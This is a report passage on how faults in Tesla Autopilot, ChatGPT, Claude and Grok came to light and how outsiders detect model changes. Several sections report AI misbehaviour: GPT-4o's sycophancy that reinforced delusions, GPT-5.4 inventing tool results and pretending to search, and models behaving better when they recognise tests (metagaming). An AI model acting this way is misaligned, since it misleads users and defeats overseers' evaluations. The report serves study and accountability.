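NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. It identified 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths, according to Fortune (2024). Without mileage data, those totals cannot show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous. NHTSA based its case on how the crashes happened, and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road and encouraged them to trust it too much. The agency called the difference between what drivers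 expected and what the system could do a "critical safety gap", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months*.

NHTSA treated drivers' inattention as foreseeable and therefore partly a matter of design, although Tesla could have argued that drivers who looked away were ignoring its instructions. After about two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update meant to improve those controls and reduce confusion about when the system was on.

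In April 2024, after 20 more crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. By January 2026, Tesla had installed it in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures how many cars received the update, not whether it worked.

California's DMV, which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising over the names of its driving automation features. After a hearing in July 2025, a judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. In December the DMV accepted the finding that the names were misleading but reduced the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It suspended neither licence immediately, but gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended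 for 30 days.

Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and avoided the suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, saying in a complaint dated 13 February that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser.

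The DMV issued its decision more than four and a half years after the advertising it condemned, and Tesla paid no fine under it. Anyone could have compared the name "Full Self-Driving" with the instruction to supervise as soon as Tesla published them. The crash reports added evidence of what happened when people acted on the name, but NHTSA considers marketing outside the scope of its crash-reporting order.

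### What reporting, recalls and vehicle identity add

NHTSA requires a full and truthful crash report by a set date, so leaving something out is itself an offence. The authorities could penalise Cruise for its reports without proving that it was to blame for the woman's injuries. A company that volunteers a false account of its product is harder to pursue, because the authority first has to find a law that the statement broke.

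The duty to report crashes did not cover the Waymo cars that passed school buses, because the cars hit nobody. NHTSA could still investigate, since it may consider evidence from any source, but it needed a journalist, a school district or the company to bring the problem to its attention.

These recalls did not require returning cars to a garage, and Waymo had corrected its software more than three weeks before it filed. Waymo still had to disclose publicly what had gone wrong, which software releases had the fault, how many vehicles ran them and when it learned of the fault. The filing also gave NHTSA a specific claim to test, and the agency opened inquiries into both Tesla's and Waymo's remedies. Companies have a reason to file recalls themselves because NHTSA can order one if they refuse.

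All of this depends on being able to tell vehicles apart. Every car has an identification number and nearly all have a number plate, so a bus camera can record which car passed, the police can send a citation to its owner, and NHTSA can match two reports of the same crash or count how many cars have been updated. Someone who gets a harmful answer from a chatbot usually has no such number to quote. Even for cars, the number identifies the vehicle but not the software that was driving it, and the software's version name is one of the three items a company may ask NHTSA to keep out of the public crash reports.

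## Faults in ChatGPT and Claude in 2025 that users noticed first

Chatbot users usually cannot tell which version of the model answered them, but they may notice when its answers change. In April 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT complained that it had begun to flatter them. That August, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Both companies then published reviews that explained the faults in more detail than developers usually give about their own products.

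### How OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The fault in the model's April update was sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

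OpenAI updates its models through further training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to sample prompts, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. In April OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and trained it on newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

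An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings count for 10 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.95 to 0.81. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.80, and training starts to favour flattery.

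The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who got the new version | Users seemed to like it |
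| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some found it "slightly off" |

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not turned that research into release tests.

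OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call". It says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. But three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, OpenAI overrode a warning about the same fault that users then found.

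### The withdrawal and what it left in place

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

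Five days is quick compared with the three years it took to expose the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If OpenAI had gone back to an even earlier version, it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

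Altman had also received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. OpenAI was then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. These cases do not show that the April update caused the harm, and some of the conversations began before it. Users can spot absurd flattery in a single reply and post it online, but someone who slowly comes to believe a chatbot's delusional claims is unlikely to report a fault.

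### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second account, on 2 May, OpenAI made more specific promises. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, block releases over bad behaviour even when other measures looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce even "subtle" changes and explain their known limitations.

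OpenAI started measuring sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its replacement 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the replacement were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. These results are more convincing than the test score, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training and so had in effect trained the model for this kind of test. In October 2025 OpenAI added more evaluation sets after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

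The promise to block releases is harder to check, because the public rarely learns about blocked releases. One withdrawal suggests that monitoring had some effect. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in June 2025 it removed a new version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated tools had detected more flagged content.

OpenAI has been less consistent in communicating changes. In its note for the April update, it announced improvements to memory and to problem-solving in science and maths, but described the model's new manner only as "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made it more proactive and better at guiding conversations. In June 2025 it listed known limitations in its note on a voice update, including rare sounds that resembled advertisements. But in its notes for four updates to its fast "Instant" models between February and May 2026, it described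 better tone and clearer answers and listed no known limitations in the models' behaviour.

A change in January 2026 broke the promise more clearly. On 10 January OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings, and by mistake shortened it at a third. OpenAI disclosed this in a release notes entry dated 4 February, the day it corrected the mistake. It could have announced the two intended reductions in advance.

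### Anthropic's three faults in August and September 2025

The Claude complaints had a different cause. Faults in the computers and software that ran the model were spoiling some of its answers, though Anthropic had not retrained it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Began | Corrected | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 4 September, reaching Anthropic's own services and Google Cloud by 16 September | Sonnet 4 |
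| A wrong setting made the model choose very unlikely words, such as Thai ones in an English answer | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| A software fault could discard the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The third fault surfaced when Anthropic repaired an earlier one. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, then picks from the likelier ones. Anthropic's chips did parts of this calculation at different levels of precision, which could cause the likeliest word to be dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault in a shortcut for finding the likeliest words. This fault depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it,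 so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

The first fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during the episode. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier status notice that mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests.

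Both descriptions can be accurate, because each person sends many requests. If 0.8 per cent of requests go wrong at random, about 30 per cent of people who send 45 requests will encounter the fault at least once. The faults actually clustered, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had much worse service than average.

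Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month because the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Its tests did not show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a faulty line, sees an error message and corrects the line will still pass the test, even though the user has had to wait. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's server change.

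Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not see the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. User reports of bad answers made it easier for engineers to examine conversations that Anthropic already held.

Anthropic published its full review on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). It promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live system and better tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations. It also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot directly confirm this.

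### A similar episode in 2026

Claude Code users complained again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
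- On 26 March it tried to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A fault made the program clear it at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic corrected this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April after a broader set of tests showed a 3 per cent drop on one of them.

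Anthropic's staff and tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had, and two unrelated experiments made the memory fault harder to see. The company promised that more staff would use the public version and that it would run broad tests on every change to the system prompt. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which partly compensated them.

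LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of "silently" degrading the product for seven weeks before explaining why. The accusation is unfair to the first change, which Anthropic says it explained in a message inside the program, but it fits the other two better. Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, yet it had accepted slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, as measured in its own tests, in return for speed. Like OpenAI's cuts to thinking time, this was a deliberate trade-off that some customers experienced as a fault.

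### What developers can see in their own traffic

Both companies had millions of conversations that contained evidence of these faults. A developer can use that evidence in several ways, but each would have helped with only some of the faults.

User ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, but they would not have exposed sycophancy, because people often approve of answers that agree with them. Ratings can reveal a fault that users dislike if it is common enough. Suppose people give a thumbs-down to 1 per cent of normal answers and 10 per cent of faulty ones. If 0.8 per cent of answers are faulty, the overall thumbs-down rate rises only from 1 to 1.07 per cent, which a busy service could easily miss. If 16 per cent are faulty, it rises to 2.44 per cent. Sorting the ratings by type of server would have shown the problem much earlier, because the thumbs-down rate would have been 10 per cent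 on the wrong servers and 1 per cent on the right ones.

An A/B test gives two groups of users different versions at the same time, so a busy week or a news event affects both groups alike. OpenAI ran one and drew the wrong conclusion, because it measured whether people liked the new version and came back to it. The test could have exposed the fault if OpenAI had also counted sycophantic answers in each group. A sample of 500 answers from each version would usually have been enough to detect a rise in their share from 5 to 10 per cent. An A/B test would have helped less with Anthropic's misrouted requests, because nobody treated the server change of 29 August as a new version that needed comparing.

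Automatic classifiers are programs, often language models, that label answers by type. They can check far more conversations than human reviewers can, but somebody has to decide what they should detect. A simple classifier could have detected Thai words in answers to English questions, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters. A sycophancy classifier would probably have detected the GPT-4o fault within hours of release.

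Developers can also summarise conversations without letting staff read them. Software removes names and account details, a model sorts the conversations into categories, and staff see only the totals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A count like this in March 2025 might have shown that the emails to Altman were part of a wider pattern. It would have been less useful to Anthropic's engineers, who needed the exact prompts to reproduce a fault.

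### Testing a new model on recent conversations

All of these methods find a fault only after some users have encountered it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method OpenAI developed for using real conversations to look for faults before release. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts the known kinds. The researchers use the counts as forecasts, which they can compare with real traffic after release.

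The researchers tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims to have finished a task.

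OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7. The method predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in seven.

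The results for GPT-5.4 were more mixed. These are some of its rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
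| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method predicted the large rise in false claims about tools very well, but it was wrong by a factor of 21 on the calculator trick, which it expected to become rarer. It also forecast slight falls in emotional reliance and in reinforcing delusions, the two categories closest to the harm reported from GPT-4o, but both rose. The method's record of 12 correct predictions out of 13 excludes these two categories because it covers only disallowed content.

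The replay method was about as accurate on average as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, including eight of the 11 where the rate had changed by at least half, which matter most for a release decision.

Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay system and the live one. They saw this by replaying conversations from GPT-5.4's release with GPT-5.4 itself, which should have reproduced the real rates but did not always. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

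OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", but the forecasts behind the main results were made after the release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved their system and registered a revised set on 20 April. They first looked at the real outcomes the next day, so they could not have fitted the revised forecasts to them. The main analysis also includes later corrections, which made the method look less accurate.

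Replaying conversations could have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, since the flattery was common and visible in single replies. But sycophancy is not among the 20 categories, so the automated audit would have had to detect it, or OpenAI would have had to add a measure for it. The method would not have caught Anthropic's 2025 faults, which arose on the live servers after the models' release. It also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it tests only one reply at a time.

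Forecasting is useful for accountability mainly because a developer can publish a number before release and compare it with a count afterwards. Outsiders still depend on the developer for the count, but they can run a weaker version of the test on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores this approach further. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data.

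### When a model recognises a test

Real conversations also help because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classified 99 to 100 per cent of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many tests recognisable.

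A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about who was checking its work, which they call metagaming. Such thoughts appeared in 62 per cent of records from tests for scheming and 76 per cent from tests for cheating on tasks, but in only 0.12 per cent of real conversations and 0.08 per cent of replayed ones.

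Models' awareness of being tested has already changed the results of some alignment tests, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted the results were worth much, according to the model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that some alignment training on OpenAI's o3 at least doubled its awareness of tests.

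Neither company attributed its 2025 faults to a model recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI had no sycophancy test for GPT-4o to recognise, and Anthropic's faults lay outside the model. Recognising tests matters more for deliberate misbehaviour, where a model can benefit from behaving well only while it believes someone is checking.

Agents are also harder to test without their noticing, because they act on files and websites as well as writing replies. An unreleased agent could do real damage if a replay gave it access to live systems, so OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. If the imitation is crude, the agent might recognise the test. In trials on staff coding sessions, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time at first. That rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, once the imitating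 model could consult the original session, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI used this kind of replay before releasing GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was of low severity.

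## Changes to a model behind an unchanged name

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests to the model and receive answers. Each request names a model. The name may refer to a snapshot, a fixed version that the customer can call again later, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. It may also be an alias, such as gpt-4o, which the developer can point to a new version without changing the name. If the company behind the housing office's letter-sorting program rents a model under an alias, the program can get worse in March even though no one at that company changed it.

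*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that affects a released system's behaviour and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date. Moving an alias to a new version is not silent if the provider announces it. But much of what shapes a model's answers is not part of the version that the name refers to.

### What can change

| What changes | Why it matters | Example |
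|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training or a replacement model can alter any answer | DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months |
| Numerical precision | Storing each weight with fewer digits saves money and can shift answers | Together AI states that it runs gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format; Groq runs the same weights without stating the precision |
| System prompt | It applies to every conversation | xAI's chatbot Grok, three times in 2025 |
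| Filters | They decide which requests and answers get through | Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default that OpenAI's own API does not |
| Routing | It decides which server or model handles a request | Anthropic's misdirected requests in August 2025 |

A provider can also change the tools a model may use, the documents it searches or how long it works on an answer. Two customers may get different systems under the same name on the same day, because they live in different regions, use different hosts or belong to different groups in an A/B test.

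In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) consider a model's name stable over some period and group of users if every request in that context reaches the same configuration. They call a safety claim "unbound" if it is attached to a name that is not stable. The claim may well be true of the tested system, but nobody can tell whether customers are using that system. Ordinary software avoids this problem because a security warning can refer to a version that never changes.

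Developers usually change a model behind an unchanged name for routine maintenance, but this still makes it harder to hold anyone to account. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI replaced it with.

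### Grok's system prompt in 2025

In February 2025, users found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had instructions to ignore web sources that said Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change on 23 February. He said that an employee had made it believing it would help, and that xAI reversed it once users reported it (The Decoder, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*, 2025). He blamed the employee, who had previously worked at OpenAI and had not asked for approval (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025), but xAI had let one person change the instructions for every user.

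On 14 May somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to the company's statement in IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies. This time xAI had a review process, but whoever made the change bypassed it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

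xAI did not disclose who made the change or exactly how. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that Grok produced its own version of the instruction when users asked, but a chatbot's account of its prompt may be invented.

The third incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update restored outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks on X. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the old instructions included not avoiding politically incorrect statements, and that Grok began to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours, less than two months after xAI had promised constant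 monitoring. On 9 July Musk blamed users, saying Grok had been "too compliant" with them, but xAI later blamed its own update.

By then xAI was publishing its prompts, which let people argue about the instructions. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users objected that same week to a new instruction for Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. But publication did not expose the fault. The developer and blogger Simon Willison searched the published history for a sentence that xAI had quoted from the faulty prompt and found that it had never appeared there. xAI updated that history by hand. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

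xAI's explanation may account for the missing sentence, since the old instructions came in through a different piece of code. In that case the published file was accurate as far as it went, but it was not a full record of what Grok received. A reader who checked it on the morning of 8 July would have found nothing wrong. In February, by contrast, users could see the offending instruction because xAI did not stop Grok from revealing its prompt.

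Of the eight companies covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic has published the prompts for its website and phone apps since August 2024 and logs the changes, but it leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Before chatbots became popular, researchers had noticed that commercial AI services changed over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites an early study of machine-learning APIs that found significant shifts in a third of the services it tested.

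The subject drew wide public attention in July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. They asked each version whether certain numbers were prime. The March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many users took the results as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

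Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had measured changes in behaviour, which readers had mistaken for a loss of ability. All the numbers in the test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version could tell which numbers were prime, but the March version's habit earned almost full marks on the test and the June version's almost none. The programming answers had failed largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which a person copying the code would have left out.

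Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes and still found a fall in accuracy, from 84 to 51 per cent. They attributed part of it to another change in behaviour: the June version was less likely to work step by step when asked. A customer whose product relied on the old behaviour would have had a problem whether the model had lost ability or only behaved differently. The study was not evidence of silent updates, because it compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, as Chauvin and colleagues point out.

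### OpenAI's own marker

A customer who wants to know whether a model has changed might first check the data the provider returns. OpenAI's older API returns each answer with a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced the answer. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of a change.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt from the same account with the same settings every time, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side. The alias gpt-4.1 returned 223 different codes. Even the steadiest snapshot, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37, and the most common of these appeared in only 18.8 per cent of its answers.

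The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. But a field that takes dozens of values in two months is useless as a warning of change. It apparently reflects hardware and serving software as well as the model, and OpenAI has not explained exactly what it covers. Most of the new codes may have marked changes that did not affect the answers. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

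### Detecting changes from probabilities

An outsider can also test the model's behaviour directly. Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to do this, which is to send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply.

Almost any change to a model's weights slightly shifts the probabilities from which it picks a token, even when the token it writes stays the same. These probabilities are therefore useful for detecting changes. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones, usually the top 5 to 20.

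They also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because providers process many customers' requests together and spread them over different chips. The researchers therefore take several samples from each of two periods and compare the averages. If a token is missing from one sample's list, they give it the lowest value in that list. For *n* tokens, with average log-probabilities *a*ᵢ in the first period and *b*ᵢ in the second, the test statistic is

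*S* = (1/*n*) × (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|).

Here is a small case with invented numbers.

| Token | Average in first period | Average in second period | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −0.20 | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| X | −2.10 | −2.00 | 0.10 |
| The | −3.00 | −3.11 | 0.11 |

The differences add up to 0.27, so *S* is 0.09. To judge whether that is more than chance, the researchers use a permutation test. With ten samples from each period, for example, they pool all 20, split them at random into two new groups of ten and recalculate *S*, repeating this many times. If the model has not changed, the *S* from the real periods should be similar to those from the random splits. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give 0.09 or more, the *p*-value is 0.012. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, this would count as a change.

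To measure the test's accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. They gave some copies between 1 and 512 steps of extra training. In others, they deleted some of the weights or added random noise to them. As with the sepsis model, accuracy is given as the AUC, which here is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one.

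| Method | What it asks | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One token in reply to "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of questions an hour, with each test using several rounds. The new method's price advantage is far clearer than its accuracy advantage over the algebra test, because the margins of error on the two accuracy figures overlap. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a light form of retraining that changes the weights much less. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over exactly to the much larger models that companies sell.

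The low cost let the researchers monitor 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers. Over the total time they watched the endpoints, this is a rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

Companies that host other developers' open models accounted for most of the detected changes. Fireworks had nine in the equivalent of 4.1 years of observation. The researchers detected one change at xAI and none on OpenAI's own API, where they watched 19 endpoints for the equivalent of 6.9 years. One of those endpoints was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprints in two months of 2025. The periods differ, but the lack of detected changes supports the view that most of OpenAI's fingerprints reflect changes too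 small to matter.

Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method also depends on the providers' cooperation. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, which resells access to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests impossible there.

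### Detecting changes from the output alone

Several of the same researchers then developed a method that needs only the text a model returns. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely reply.

The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. A model gives each token a score. If only two tokens, A and B, matter, and A's score exceeds B's by *d*, then at temperature *T* the model writes A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

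Suppose A and B are exactly tied, and a small update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, a change an outsider would need many thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50 to 99.995 per cent. For an ordinary prompt, where A already leads by 1, the same update has no visible effect at low temperature, because the model wrote A every time before and still does. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature falls towards zero, the strength of the signal grows without limit for a tied prompt and shrinks to nothing for any other.

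Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and small fluctuations between runs make near-ties behave like ties. To find near-ties, the researchers send a model many very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one distinct reply. They choose five of these prompts and record 50 replies to each as a reference. For every later check, they send each of the five prompts three more times and compare the mix of replies with the reference.

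If two replies are equally likely, three in a row will match by chance one time in four, so matching replies to a single prompt are weak evidence. All five prompts would each get three matching replies by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

This method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine small models, with hourly full checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 to reach 0.88. The researchers found at least one border input for 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints where the model reasons before it answers and the provider hides that reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token.

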